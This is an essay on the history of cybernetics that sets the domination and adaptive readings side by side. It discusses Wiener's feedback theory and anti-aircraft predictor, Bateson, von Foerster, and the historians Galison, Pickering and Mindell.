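# Two histories of cybernetics: a science of command, or a way of coping with complex systems

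## Cybernetics and the two stories told about it

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. It took shape during and just after the Second World War, when mathematicians, engineers and physiologists in the United States and Britain noticed that they were working on much the same problems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), coined the name in 1947 and set out the subject in *Cybernetics* (1948). According to Peter Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, it gradually stopped being a separate field during the 1970s, though robotics, cognitive science and artificial intelligence took over parts of it.

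Historians tell the story of cybernetics in two ways. In the domination reading, it is a science of command, surveillance or government that grew out of gun-aiming and the Cold War. In the adaptive reading, its most interesting work came from a handful of British researchers who built odd machines and looked for ways to cope with systems that nobody can fully know or master.

### What Wiener claimed in 1948

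Wiener's central claim was that communication and control form a single subject, whether in a machine or in living tissue. Engineers, statisticians and physiologists had been exploring the same ground under different names, and some of the work had been done three or four times. Their fields shared the concept of the message, which Wiener defined as a sequence of measurable events spread out in time, whether wires, levers or nerves carried it. He measured the information in a message by the choices it settles, and his unit was one decision between two equally likely alternatives, so a message that could have only one content carries no information.

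Wiener and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth coined "cybernetics" from the Greek word for steersman because every existing term leaned towards one discipline or another. "Governor", the name for the device that holds a steam engine at a steady speed, comes from the same Greek word through Latin. Wiener considered James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors the first significant paper on the subject.

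The evidence for the claim was partly medical. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow knew from their wartime work on gun-aiming systems that a device which corrects its errors too sharply will overshoot further each time until it oscillates wildly. They asked Rosenblueth whether any patient did the same when reaching for a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, often associated with injury to the cerebellum.

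Wiener and Rosenblueth later tested the analogy in the laboratory. They loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap set it contracting rhythmically, then used a method engineers had designed for controlling machinery to calculate how fast it should contract. The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions a second, which was in the right range. The observed rates ran from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, which seems generous given that spread, and the two men were still looking for confirmation in the autumn of 1947.

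### Feedback and the black box

Feedback means returning information about a result to whatever produced it. A household thermostat is the standard example. If the dial is set to 20 degrees, the thermostat opens the boiler's fuel supply when the room falls below that temperature and cuts it off when the room rises above it. The temperature the boiler produces therefore determines whether the boiler keeps running. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error, shrinking the gap between result and goal. The thermostat responds the same way whether the room was cooled by an open window or a hard frost.

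Wiener gave the algebra. In the simplest case, suppose a motor multiplies whatever drives it by a factor A, and a device subtracts a fraction λ of the output from the original input X. The drive is then X − λ × output, and a line of rearranging gives:

output = X × A / (1 + λA)

If A = 100 and λ = 0.1, the output is about 9.1 times the input. If the motor then loses half its strength, so that A = 50, the output falls only to about 8.3 times the input, a loss of about 8 per cent. Without feedback, the output would have fallen by half. Feedback therefore makes performance depend much less on the load or on the condition of the machinery.

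A problem appears when information arrives late. Wiener worked out the case of a pure delay and found that λ then has a limit of 1. Each correction responds to an error that has already passed, so a correction larger than the error produces a bigger error in the opposite direction, and the swings grow. A badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing in this way.

A black box is a system that people study only through its inputs and outputs, either ignoring or not knowing what is inside. A householder who turns the dial and watches the thermometer without ever taking the cover off treats the thermostat as a black box. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian Peter Galison, traces the term to wartime radar work, where engineers needed to know what a circuit did without knowing how it was wired.

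In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener described a way of copying such a box. The experimenter feeds the same random electrical noise into the unknown circuit and a set of circuits of known design, then adjusts the mixture of known circuits until the two outputs match. The copy then does what the original does, although its internal structure may be entirely different. The experimenter can therefore reproduce and predict the box's behaviour without finding its mechanism. This might be useful when the thing in the box is an enemy out of reach or a brain too complicated to take apart.

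### The people

The American group formed around Wiener. In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published a paper that explained purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback. That year the brain researcher Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts described networks of nerve cells as networks of logical switches. Wiener and John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers, called a meeting at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories supplied the mathematical theory of information.

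From 1946 to 1953 many of these people met at the Macy conferences, a series of ten meetings held by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation. Each brought together about twenty researchers for two days of informal papers, argument and meals. McCulloch and the foundation's organiser, Frank Fremont-Smith, added psychologists and social scientists, among them the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Bateson and Mead pressed Wiener to apply cybernetics to social problems. Wiener declined, arguing that good statistics need long runs of data under constant conditions, and that in economics or sociology the conditions change before the run is long enough to be useful.

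In Britain, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby had written about feedback in adaptive systems in 1940, three years before the American paper, as Husbands, Holland and Wheeler point out in *The Mechanical Mind in History* (2008). Ashby later built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units that rearranged itself until it was stable. Grey Walter, who studied the electrical activity of the brain, built small wheeled robots that wandered about and headed for a light when their batteries ran low. Both men belonged to the Ratio Club, a London discussion group, as did the mathematician Alan Turing. Ashby strongly influenced two younger men, Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask. Beer applied cybernetics to managing companies and, in Chile, a national economy. Pask built machines for art and teaching, and a "growing" electrochemical device meant to act as an ear.

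The two groups knew each other. Wiener spent three weeks in England in 1947 and discussed the subject with Turing. He found interest there about as great and as well informed as in the United States, though there was less money and nobody had yet brought the separate lines of research together. McCulloch was a guest at the Ratio Club's first meeting, and Asaro reports that many of the club's members visited the Macy conferences.

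### Two readings and their historians

Unease about cybernetics begins with Wiener. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he warned that automatic factories would do to routine mental work what the steam shovel had done to digging. He took this warning to officials of an American trade union federation, who were sympathetic but could do little. He wrote that scientists in the new field could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". Some colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the field's contribution to the concentration of power, but Wiener thought this "a very slight hope".

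Historians who take the domination reading see more in this than a risk of misuse. In their account, the basic method of cybernetics came from war: researchers treated a human being as an opaque mechanism, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, and used that relation to forestall its next move. They applied the method first to enemy pilots, then to gunners on their own side, and later to workers, voters and minds in general. On this view, feedback makes command more effective because it lets those at the centre detect and correct deviations anywhere. Cyberneticians presented the erasure of the line between people and machines as a scientific discovery, but it seems to these historians to be a by-product of designing weapons.

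The adaptive reading starts from work in mental hospitals and brain laboratories. In its main text, *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), the sociologist Andrew Pickering argues that the British cyberneticians saw the world as ultimately unknowable and always liable to produce something new. In such a world nobody can work out the right action in advance and then impose it, so people have to act, see what happens and adjust. This view also changes the account of the brain. Artificial intelligence researchers have pictured the brain since the 1950s as an organ for representing things and deliberating about them. In *Brains, selves and spirituality in the history of cybernetics*, Pickering (2008) describes the cybernetic brain as "just another organ of the body" whose purpose was to act.

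The main historians asked different questions. Galison, in a 1994 article that shares its title with the later interview, wanted to explain how Wiener's picture of an enemy pilot grew into a picture of human nature. Edwards, in *The closed world* (1996), wanted to show how computers served the Cold War as tools, metaphors and political icons. The book covers continental air defence, nuclear strategy, Vietnam and the "Star Wars" missile shield, and Edwards reads the Macy conferences as part of the same story. Philip Mirowski, in *Machine Dreams* (2002), asked how economists came to think of people and markets as information processors, and what military patronage had to do with it. Pickering wanted to recover a way of doing science that had nearly disappeared and might still be worth taking up. Ronald Kline, in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), asked why Americans ended up living in an "information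 age" when cybernetics had once been the more exciting word. Kline fits neither camp neatly. The argument continues in a collection of essays that the philosopher Yuk Hui completed in autumn 2023, which includes N. Katherine Hayles's chapter "Detoxifying Cybernetics".

### Where the readings part

The two camps disagree partly about whom to include. A history that starts from Wiener, von Neumann and Shannon leads to computers and air defence. Pickering's main figures are Walter, Ashby, Beer and Pask, together with Bateson and the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, and *Cybernetics in Action*, a review of Pickering's book, remarks on how little computer science the book contains. Bateson is hard to place because he attended the Macy conferences with von Neumann and Pickering also includes him among the British.

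The camps also disagree about whether to judge a science by its origins or by its use. Galison stresses that the war, in which radar alone cost two billion dollars, made thousands of engineers familiar with black boxes and feedback. He thinks the experience of facing an unreachable, calculating enemy had a very deep effect. In the interview he published with Najafi, he grants that the ideas were also put to other uses, saying that "Bateson is not trying to kill people with torpedoes". Pickering calls the objection to cybernetics' military origins a "doctrine of original sin" and would rather look at what people did with the science. But according to *Cybernetics in Action*, he also answers the objection by pointing to the psychiatric roots of the British work, which is itself an appeal to origins.

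The two histories also differ over the word "control". Asaro describes cybernetics as the science of "command and control", whereas Wiener's subtitle has "control and communication". To historians of domination, control means that one party gives orders and others must comply. Pickering means something closer to mutual adjustment, or to what Pask called conversation, an exchange that is open-ended and productive for both sides. Wiener's own examples lend support to both readings. One is a railway signalman who receives confirmation that his switches have moved as ordered, much as a sailor repeats an order to show that he has understood it. Another is a ship's steering engine, which keeps correcting the rudder against whatever force resists it.

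### Four questions

A feedback loop can serve either kind of control, so finding one in a machine or an organisation does little to show which kind is at work. It helps more to ask who sets the goal. The same thermostat circuit can be used in a private house, where the occupant sets the temperature, and in a rented block, where the landlord may lock it at 17 degrees.

The two heating systems differ in who has to adapt. The heating in the private house adjusts to the people who live there, while the tenants in the rented block have to put on jumpers.

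A thermostat works without a model of what it controls. It compares one reading with one setting and contains no description of the walls or the weather. Wiener's wartime predictor needed a model because a shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gunner had to aim ahead of it. This difference matters for the two readings of cybernetics because someone has to watch and record the thing to be controlled in order to build a model of it. A controller without a model needs far less knowledge, but it can react only after something has gone wrong.

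Funders often choose the problem that researchers work on. American war research funds paid for Wiener's work on aiming guns, the Macy Foundation paid for the conversations with anthropologists, and the Rockefeller Foundation backed the experiments on nerve and muscle at a cardiology institute in Mexico City. All three projects drew on the same ideas about feedback. A grant does not determine how people later use the results, so the source of the money is weaker evidence about a piece of work than the goal somebody built into it.

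## Steering and command: two meanings of control

Both readings of cybernetics can appeal to its name. The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* describes the Greek steersman as a man guiding a frail ship through stormy seas, and calls cybernetics "a theory of messiness". *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, an essay in the domination tradition, takes the same word as a sign that the science was about "the controller in all systems of information", from the heartbeat to foreign policy. (The essay is shaky on facts. It dates the first Macy meetings to 1943, three years too early.)

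### From Plato's pilot to Wiener's

Vallee notes in *History of Cybernetics* that Plato used steering as an image of government in the *Republic* and the *Gorgias*. The pilot in the *Gorgias* is modest. He brings his passengers and their goods safely through great danger, charges a small fare, and does not claim to know whether he did them a favour.

The French physicist André-Marie Ampère used the image to name a science. He was classifying all human knowledge in his *Essai sur la philosophie des sciences* and wanted a word for the art of governing, so he made *cybernétique* from the Greek. It appears in the second volume, published in 1843. The Polish writer Trentowski also proposed a version of the word, in a book on management. The American Society for Cybernetics points out that the first people to use the word meant the regulation of societies, not machines.

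Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, says that he learned of both men only after he had chosen the name. His two accounts differ on who chose it. Nemenyi (2019), in *What is an internet?*, notes that Wiener shares the credit with Rosenblueth in *Cybernetics* but takes it alone in the later book. In either case, Ampère's science of government cannot have influenced the choice, so it is not evidence of what Wiener intended.

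Wiener did have governors in mind. In most of them, as Maxwell explained in *On Governors*, a weight swings outwards as a shaft spins faster, and works a brake or a valve. Maxwell called some of these devices moderators, which add resistance as the speed rises. A moderator only reduces the effect of a disturbance. If the load on the engine drops, the engine settles at a somewhat higher speed than before. A true governor keeps adding resistance for as long as the speed is above normal, which returns the engine to its normal speed. With both devices, the engineer chooses the normal speed.

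### What soldiers mean by command

In the armed forces, "command" has a legal meaning. *MCDP 6* (U.S. Marine Corps, 1996), a manual on command and control, quotes the official American definition of command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". This is a relation between people, and it holds even if no information comes back to the commander. The foreword gives the purpose of command and control as deciding and acting "faster than an adversary".

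The same doctrine allows for plenty of feedback, though. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics* contrasts centralised control, in which "only one person does the thinking", with decentralised control, in which "control is felt as feedback" about the effects of an action. The manual's chapter *Creating Effective Command and Control* recommends what soldiers call mission command, in which seniors assign the mission and explain the intention behind it, and subordinates choose how to carry it out. Asaro writes "command and control" where Wiener wrote "control and communication", but the change matters less than one might expect, because a modern army relies on feedback while keeping its chain of command.

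### One ship, three kinds of control

Take a ship crossing a strait 30 nautical miles wide, heading due east at 10 knots, while the tide runs north at 2 knots.

Under command, the captain says "steer due east". The helmsman repeats the order and turns the wheel, and the steering engine holds the rudder at the angle the wheel has set. Everybody obeys perfectly, but three hours later the ship reaches the far shore six miles north of the harbour, because the captain heard only that the helmsman had obeyed.

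Under steering, the owner names the harbour and leaves the rest to the helmsman, who looks for the harbour lights every few minutes and turns the bow back towards them. The ship arrives by a slightly curved path, and nobody has to measure the tide. A helmsman who knew the tide could point the bow about 11.5 degrees south of east from the start (the angle whose sine is 2/10) and cross in a straight line, taking about four minutes longer than in still water. *An Introduction to Cybernetic Synergy*, a management text, explains cybernetics with a similar example, a boat that a river carries off its course. It describes cybernetics as having a goal and taking action to achieve it, and it treats the goal, reaching the far bank, as given. Mission command is also steering, because the subordinate has considerable freedom in how to reach the goal but cannot change it.

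An example of mutual adjustment is four co-owners of a fishing boat who leave at dawn without deciding where they will land. One wants to try the northern grounds, another has seen birds feeding to the west, then the wind gets up and somebody is sick. By evening they put into a harbour none of them had mentioned at breakfast. Like the cargo ship's helmsman, they made corrections all day, but theirs changed the destination as well as the heading. Pask's "conversation" is also a form of mutual adjustment.

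Mutual adjustment can also go badly. Bateson (1972) illustrates this in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the mallet is a flamingo and the ball is a hedgehog. Alice and the flamingo respond to each other, but neither understands what the other is doing, and the play becomes so disorderly that nobody could list the possible moves.

Real boats mix the three. Even on the fishing boat, someone will shout an order when the boom swings across, so a historian can't tell who runs the boat just from an order in the records.

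### Wiener on orders and refusals

Wiener moves from one of these meanings to the other within a few pages. In the opening chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954 edition), to control someone is to send that person a message "in the imperative mood". For the control to work, the sender must watch for replies showing that the order has been understood and obeyed, as a captain does with a helmsman. Wiener adds that giving an order to a machine is not essentially different, because the machine also sends back a signal of compliance. His description of information on the next page involves no orders. Information is what passes between people and their surroundings while they adapt to those surroundings and alter them.

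Wiener could treat this as one argument because his theory of messages covers all of it. The theory is sound as engineering, since a telephone line carries orders and suggestions in the same way. But when applied to control between people, it leaves out whether the recipient can say no. Ashby kept the same breadth when he adopted Wiener's definition in 1956 and summed it up as "the art of steermanship", although he also gave regulation and control separate formal meanings.

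The gap is odd, because Wiener said a good deal about refusing. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his open letter to a research scientist at an aircraft company, who had asked for a copy of a wartime paper to help with guided missiles. Wiener refused to send it, arguing that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up putting "unlimited powers in the hands of the people" they least trusted, and that he would not do the same.

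The 1950 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* is an openly political book. Steve Heims, in his introduction to the 1989 reprint, quotes passages that Wiener later dropped. In one, Wiener attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none go back up, an ideal he attributed to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". He offered the book as a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings". In its last pages he accused the Church, the Communist Party and a new American rigidity of crushing freedom of opinion between them, and described the FBI as a political censor. He also complained that Americans worshipped "know-how as opposed to know-what". By know-what he meant working out what one's purposes ought to be, a question he raised again in 1960, about machines.

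The 1954 edition dropped much of this. Heims is not surprised that a publisher at the height of the McCarthy years would prefer a different emphasis, though Wiener must have agreed to the cuts. Readers who know only the later edition see a more philosophical Wiener and are likely to underestimate how much he disliked command.

Still, Wiener's protest against one-way orders is limited by itself, because people in command can let messages travel upwards without giving up any authority. An employer can put up a suggestion box, for example, and a general can demand quicker reports from the front.

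### Bateson on purpose

Bateson thought the trouble began as soon as someone fixed on a goal. He set out the argument in his position paper for a conference he chaired in Austria in July 1968, on the effects of conscious purpose on human adaptation. A person wants D, notices that B leads to C and C leads to D, and so does B. But bodies, societies and forests are full of loops, in which D also affects B. Someone who attends only to what helps them get D will see "only arcs of circuits" and be surprised by the rest of the loop.

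Bateson's example is Prohibition. The law banned alcohol, and American society responded by producing a new profession, the bootlegger, which kept up the supply. Police forces then changed to deal with the bootleggers. When people proposed repeal, the bootleggers and possibly the police had reasons to defend the ban. Bateson described medicine similarly, as "a bag of tricks" that doctors had assembled by going after one disease at a time. He admitted that some of the tricks, including the polio vaccine, were very valuable. But he worried that modern machinery lets people pursue such partial aims with enough force to wreck the larger system.

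Bateson said that human beings are parts of larger systems and concluded that "the part can never control the whole". Even Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, needed spies to tell him what Germans were saying about his propaganda. He then had to respond to what they said, so he could not have simple one-way control.

The Goebbels example does not support Bateson's point. Goebbels could change his wording in response to public opinion while keeping the same aims. His spies helped him steer, as harbour lights help a helmsman. Control that relies on feedback can still be domination, and listening may help a dictator stay in power longer.

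A lecture Bateson gave in 1966 separates correcting a course from choosing one far more clearly than Wiener's opening chapter does. Weather makes the temperature of a house go up and down, but only a person can change the setting on the thermostat. Bateson called this setting the "bias" of the system and thought that the important moments in history were those when somebody changed it. He applied the idea to governments that were using game theory and computers to choose their next move in foreign policy. He argued that a government that follows the computer's advice confirms the rules it fed in, and that when its rivals do the same, the rules become more rigid with every round. Bateson thought the real problem was how to change the rules. He hoped that cybernetics might supply "a means of changing our philosophy of control", though he warned that nobody could trust it "to keep us from sin".

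*Conscious Purpose in 2010* argues that later science has made Bateson's analysis sounder than ever and that people have paid it little attention. His diagnosis may well be right, but his remedies are much less substantial: love, the arts, contact with animals and the natural world, and religion. He also tended to write as though balance were good in itself. A family or an empire can stay in balance for generations while the people at the bottom are miserable, and someone who wants to help them will need a purpose.

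### The observer comes aboard

In 1967 Mead asked the members of the new American Society for Cybernetics, who studied goals and feedback, to study their own society as a system (reprinted in American Society for Cybernetics, 2010). She asked how many people they wanted in it, which groups they should leave out, how they would keep it from "getting steadily older", and whether they should plan to close it in ten years.

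The physicist Heinz von Foerster (1979) argued in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* that anything anyone says is said by an observer and to an observer. He objected to scientists' attempts to keep the observer's properties out of their descriptions, because an observer with no properties could not describe anything. In his example, when Mr X calls a painting obscene, his listeners learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. Von Foerster called the study of observed systems first-order cybernetics and the study of observing systems second-order cybernetics. Glanville, in *Second Order Cybernetics*, dates the development of the latter to 1968–1975.

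Von Foerster took from Pask a version of the distinction that bears on control. An observer can state the system's purpose or his own. Somebody on the quay who says "that ship is bound for Rotterdam" is stating the system's purpose, while a sailor who says "I am going to Rotterdam" is stating his own, and could have said something else. Von Foerster concluded that a cybernetics of society must let people state their own purposes, because otherwise "somebody else will determine a purpose for us". He added that people who do not choose their own purposes can excuse themselves by saying they were only obeying orders.

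Some cyberneticians now describe their whole field in this spirit. In *What Cybernetics Actually Is (And Why It Matters Now)*, Tuddenham (2026) drew a definition from answers that ten senior members of the American society had given in 2009. Under this definition, systems "steer, learn and converse through feedback", and observers take part in what they describe. The definition does not mention command. But these cyberneticians were explaining why their own subject is worth learning, so the definition is better evidence of what they hope for than of what cyberneticians have done.

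### Who names the port

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the owner decides where the ship goes. The novelist William Burroughs gave a dark version of this objection in a 1975 talk that Nemenyi retells. Ten people are in a lifeboat. Two of them plan to murder the other eight when they get near land, but until then they need them to row. The two would lose a fight, so they keep hold of the compass, talk about the common goal and get better at managing the rowers' mood. Nemenyi identifies the pair with the Greek *kubernetes*. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze later built on the talk in his account of how people can be governed with few orders.

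The objection succeeds against steering towards a fixed port, because the better the two murderers steer, the more likely the eight are to die. Bateson's remark about Goebbels does not answer it, since the murderers listen to the rowers very carefully. So the fact that steering is gentler than command does not by itself support the adaptive reading.

Von Foerster gives the best reply, which is that the choice of port can be part of the loop. The critic assumes that the crew's messages cannot affect that choice. On the fishing boat, the owners kept correcting the destination, among other things. If the rowers can also state their purposes and change the course accordingly, no single person chooses the port.

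This answers the logic of the objection but is a much weaker guide to practice. Von Foerster said that people *must* be allowed to state their own purposes, which is a moral demand, but people don't gain control over where they are going by declaring themselves autonomous. He also didn't explain what happens when their purposes conflict. Mead's questions about membership and closing dates come nearer to a procedure, and Beer tried to design one with his notion of control that arises from the running of an organisation itself.

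It is worth finding out whether the people who keep a particular machine or organisation running can tell where it is heading, and whether they can stop. Stopping is harder if only one person refuses to take part. In his 1947 letter, Wiener conceded that the missile researcher could get the paper from the government with enough effort, and that his own refusal to supply it was a matter of form.

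## Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor

Historians who take the domination reading base much of their case on a machine that Wiener and Bigelow developed at MIT during the war to help gunners hit aircraft. A bomber flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres in the 20 seconds a shell might take to reach it. Pilots under fire weave, so gunners cannot reliably find where to aim by extending the bomber's course in a straight line.

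*Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering up to 1945, follows the project through the files of its sponsor, the National Defense Research Committee. The committee gave Wiener a contract in December 1940, and he hired Bigelow. Their first circuit followed smooth curves well but swung violently at corners. Wiener decided that the fault lay "in the order of things", compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and turned to statistics.

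### How the predictor worked

Wiener treated the pilot and the plane as one black box. From the ground nobody can tell whether a sideways lurch came from the pilot's hand, a gust of wind or a flaw in the aircraft, and it makes no difference to the aim. The predictor took the plane's recent path and measured how closely its position at one moment was related to its position a given time later, a quantity called the autocorrelation. Its forecast was a weighted sum of past positions, which is what makes the filter linear. With readings taken once a second, the forecast for h seconds ahead is:

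forecast for time t + h = a₀x(t) + a₁x(t − 1) + a₂x(t − 2) + …

The best weights are those that make the average squared error as small as possible. They satisfy one equation for each past reading, j = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

a₀R(j) + a₁R(j − 1) + a₂R(j − 2) + … = R(h + j)

Here R(k) is the average product of two positions k seconds apart, and R(−k) equals R(k). The equations require the forecast error to be uncorrelated with every reading, because otherwise changing the weights would improve the forecast. Wiener worked in continuous time, where the sum becomes an integral, and allowed for tracking errors.

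Suppose x is the plane's distance to the right of its average course, typically about 100 metres either way. Positions one second apart have a correlation of 0.8, and positions two seconds apart a correlation of 0.4. To forecast one second ahead from two readings, the equations are:

a₀ + 0.8a₁ = 0.8

0.8a₀ + a₁ = 0.4

The solution is a₀ = 4/3 and a₁ = −2/3. If the plane is now 60 metres to the right and was 30 metres to the right a second ago, the forecast is 60 metres. If it was instead 90 metres to the right a second ago and is on its way back, the forecast is 20 metres. A straight line would have given 90 and 30 metres. The filter's forecasts are smaller because they allow for a weaving pilot's tendency to turn back.

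The forecasts worsen quickly. If older readings don't improve the forecast, the typical error in this example is about 45 metres at one second, 75 at two and 90 at three. By 20 seconds it is practically 100 metres, hardly better than aiming at the average course.

Squaring the error caused a different problem, because the best prediction could be a point where there was no plane. *109 Matching Annotations* (Hypothesis, 2022), a set of reader's notes, quotes Galison's 1994 article at length, including his account of what Wiener meant by the best prediction. If ten flight paths coincide up to a certain moment and then separate, the best prediction is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the ten planes. If eight planes carry straight on and two swing 100 metres to the right, that point is 20 metres to the right of the eight. Mindell notes that a shell was worthless unless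 it burst within about ten metres of its target, so a gunner who followed the filter would miss all ten planes, including the eight he would have hit by aiming straight ahead.

### The trials

Wiener and Bigelow needed data on how people steer under strain. They moved a spot of light quickly across a laboratory wall and asked operators to follow it with a control stick that responded late, to imitate the conflict between what a pilot sees and what he feels. Each operator was very consistent, but operators differed so much that data from one gave poor predictions of another. The predictor therefore had to start with no data on each new pilot and learn his habits in the few seconds available.

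On 1 July 1942 they demonstrated the machine to members of the committee. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who supervised the project, said it gave him "the feeling of having my mind read". The visitors found its predictions one second ahead uncanny. Warren Weaver, who ran the committee's work on aiming guns, threatened to bring a hacksaw next time and cut the table legs to look for hidden wires. But the machine could predict at most two seconds ahead, a tenth of what a gunner might need, and Weaver could not decide whether he had seen a useful miracle or a useless one.

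The two men then toured military bases to look for better data, apparently without an itinerary or permits. Weaver filed his complaint about the trip under "innocents abroad". By November Bigelow had told Weaver that the method had no practical application to aiming guns at that time, and that he doubted Wiener could bring himself to say so.

The committee used recorded tracks of real targets to compare the predictor with a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. Wiener's method did only marginally better. He accepted this but objected that the comparison used two courses, when ten or a hundred would have been more telling. His objection was fair, but such a small improvement gave gunners little reason to want a more complicated machine. The contract ended in January 1943, and the predictor never went into service. Before Wiener had his result, engineers at Bell Laboratories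 had already designed the gun director that later helped shoot down V-1 flying bombs.

Wiener gave three possible reasons for the failure: the tracking was poor, only about ten seconds of the past path were usable, and the pilot could change course while the shell was in the air. He was convinced that the last mattered most. He wrote that he still wished he had produced something "to kill a few of the enemy".

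### Galison's argument

Galison thinks the predictor mattered because of the enemy Wiener imagined while building it. Allied soldiers often spoke of the Japanese as vermin, and bomber crews felt little about the people far below them. Wiener instead imagined a skilled and rational pilot, much like the engineers trying to kill him. Because nobody on the ground could question the pilot, Wiener analysed him and his plane together as a servomechanism, the engineers' name for a device that corrects its own motion towards a goal.

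He then analysed the gunner in the same way. Wiener treated the time the gunner took to decide, the gun to turn and the shell to arrive as delays in a single mechanism. In the Najafi and Galison interview, the historian adds that someone could at least sometimes have asked the gunner what he was thinking. This seems to be the most important step in the argument, because it was a choice to ignore what an ally might say, whereas the war had made it impossible to question the enemy.

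Wiener moved on from the gunner to living things in general. On the day of the demonstration, he was already telling Stibitz that the predictor was one of the closest mechanical approaches to physiological behaviour yet made. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out the general theory in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They proposed to study any object, living or not, by relating its inputs to its outputs and leaving its structure aside. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else in time or space.

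In their examples, someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the goal, not the separate contractions of each muscle. A roulette wheel has no goal. A clock serves a purpose for its owner but doesn't move towards a final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does move towards one, and they called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

They went on to classify purposeful behaviour by its use of feedback and prediction. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, so it uses no feedback during the strike. A bloodhound follows a trail without predicting anything. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order prediction because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. A gunner firing at a bomber has the same task, but the paper never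 mentions anti-aircraft fire. Mindell attributes its biological examples partly to wartime secrecy.

The paper is more careful about people and machines than its reputation suggests. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that one analysis of behaviour could cover both, but that studying how each works inside "reveals deep differences", since organisms are largely made of proteins and machines of metal. They added that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat.

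Galison argues that the pilot over London became the model for the gunner, then the human mind and finally the universe. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring offered to list the functions of the mind so that Wiener could match each with a circuit, and soon had fourteen. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener described science as a game against "the arch-enemy, disorganization", in a passage that *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes. Wiener thought that in nature this enemy was an Augustinian devil, which is only the absence of order, so it may be hard to understand but cannot change the rules. A Manichaean devil, by contrast, wants to win and will bluff or change tactics to do it.

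The devils fit the predictor less well than this suggests. Wiener's equations assume that the statistics of the path stay the same over time, which is true of an Augustinian devil. The pilot in the equations weaves from habit and never changes his weave because somebody is studying it. A real pilot could, as a Manichaean devil would. Wiener had a cunning enemy in mind, but his mathematics would have suited the weather equally well, and his report offered the method for any series of data, including economic ones. (Researchers who decide whether to treat an AI system as an adversary have to choose between the same two devils.)

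### The engineers who came before

Galison's account moves from the enemy to the gunner, but Mindell's evidence suggests that others on the same committee had started with the gunner. In May 1941 the MIT engineer Harold Hazen returned from visiting the army's anti-aircraft research sites and wrote to Weaver that they needed to know much more about "the human being as a servo", thinking of the men on his own side. The earliest example Mindell finds of Wiener describing the human operator as part of a feedback loop is from the spring of 1942.

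That May, E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories described a man tracking a plane through a telescope as a negative feedback loop. The man's eye and brain detect the gap between the cross-hairs and the target, his muscles amplify the signal, and a handwheel turns the telescope to close the gap. If the corrections come at the wrong moment, the tracking becomes jerky. Ferrell could see this with the methods that telephone engineers used to keep amplifiers stable, and he needed no theory of the enemy.

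Mindell traces prewar feedback engineering to naval gunnery, the Sperry company's control devices, Bell's telephone amplifiers and MIT's work on electric power. Wiener hardly ever cited these engineers, and usually went straight back to Maxwell's work on governors. Mindell concludes that Wiener very skilfully put into words a pattern that was already widespread. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, also says that feedback had long been important in engineering, and that the founding step was to generalise it as far as possible. He connects the comparison of machines with animals and people to the thinking of the physiologist Rosenblueth.

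This weakens the claim that cybernetics came from one man's picture of an enemy pilot. The history is still a military one, since much of the older work was for warships. Mindell's files also contain a better example of domination than the predictor. Psychologists working for the committee wanted to predict which men would break down in battle. They examined five British seamen, two of whom had broken down during fighting off the coast of Crete, without being told which two. They tried psychiatric interviews, ink-blot tests, eye examinations and electric shocks, and none of these identified the pair. The seamen were under orders, and the psychologists tested them much as an engineer tests parts. The enemy pilot took orders only from his own side, and the predictor had so little control over him that his freedom to turn helped to defeat it.

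### Taylor on purpose

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the 1943 definition of purpose applied to almost anything. A clock might run for years and break down at midnight on New Year's Eve, or a brick might fall off a building and kill a passer-by. Each process ends in a definite relation to another object or event, and an observer could interpret that as its goal. A roulette wheel with a lead weight on its rim would also be purposeful under the definition. Taylor thought that people who called a missile "target-seeking" were using a metaphor. He compared adopting the new definition to exchanging the plus sign for the multiplication sign, "entirely correct, but scarcely significant".

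Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that a weighted roulette wheel was purposeful, but replied that it was passive, whereas a guided missile was active. They added that whether machines could be like people in some deeper sense was irrelevant to science. Their own paper contained a better answer, because it reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by an object's own error. This narrower definition includes a torpedo that turns to follow a ship, but excludes the clock and the brick, which lands in the same place even if the passer-by steps a yard to the left.

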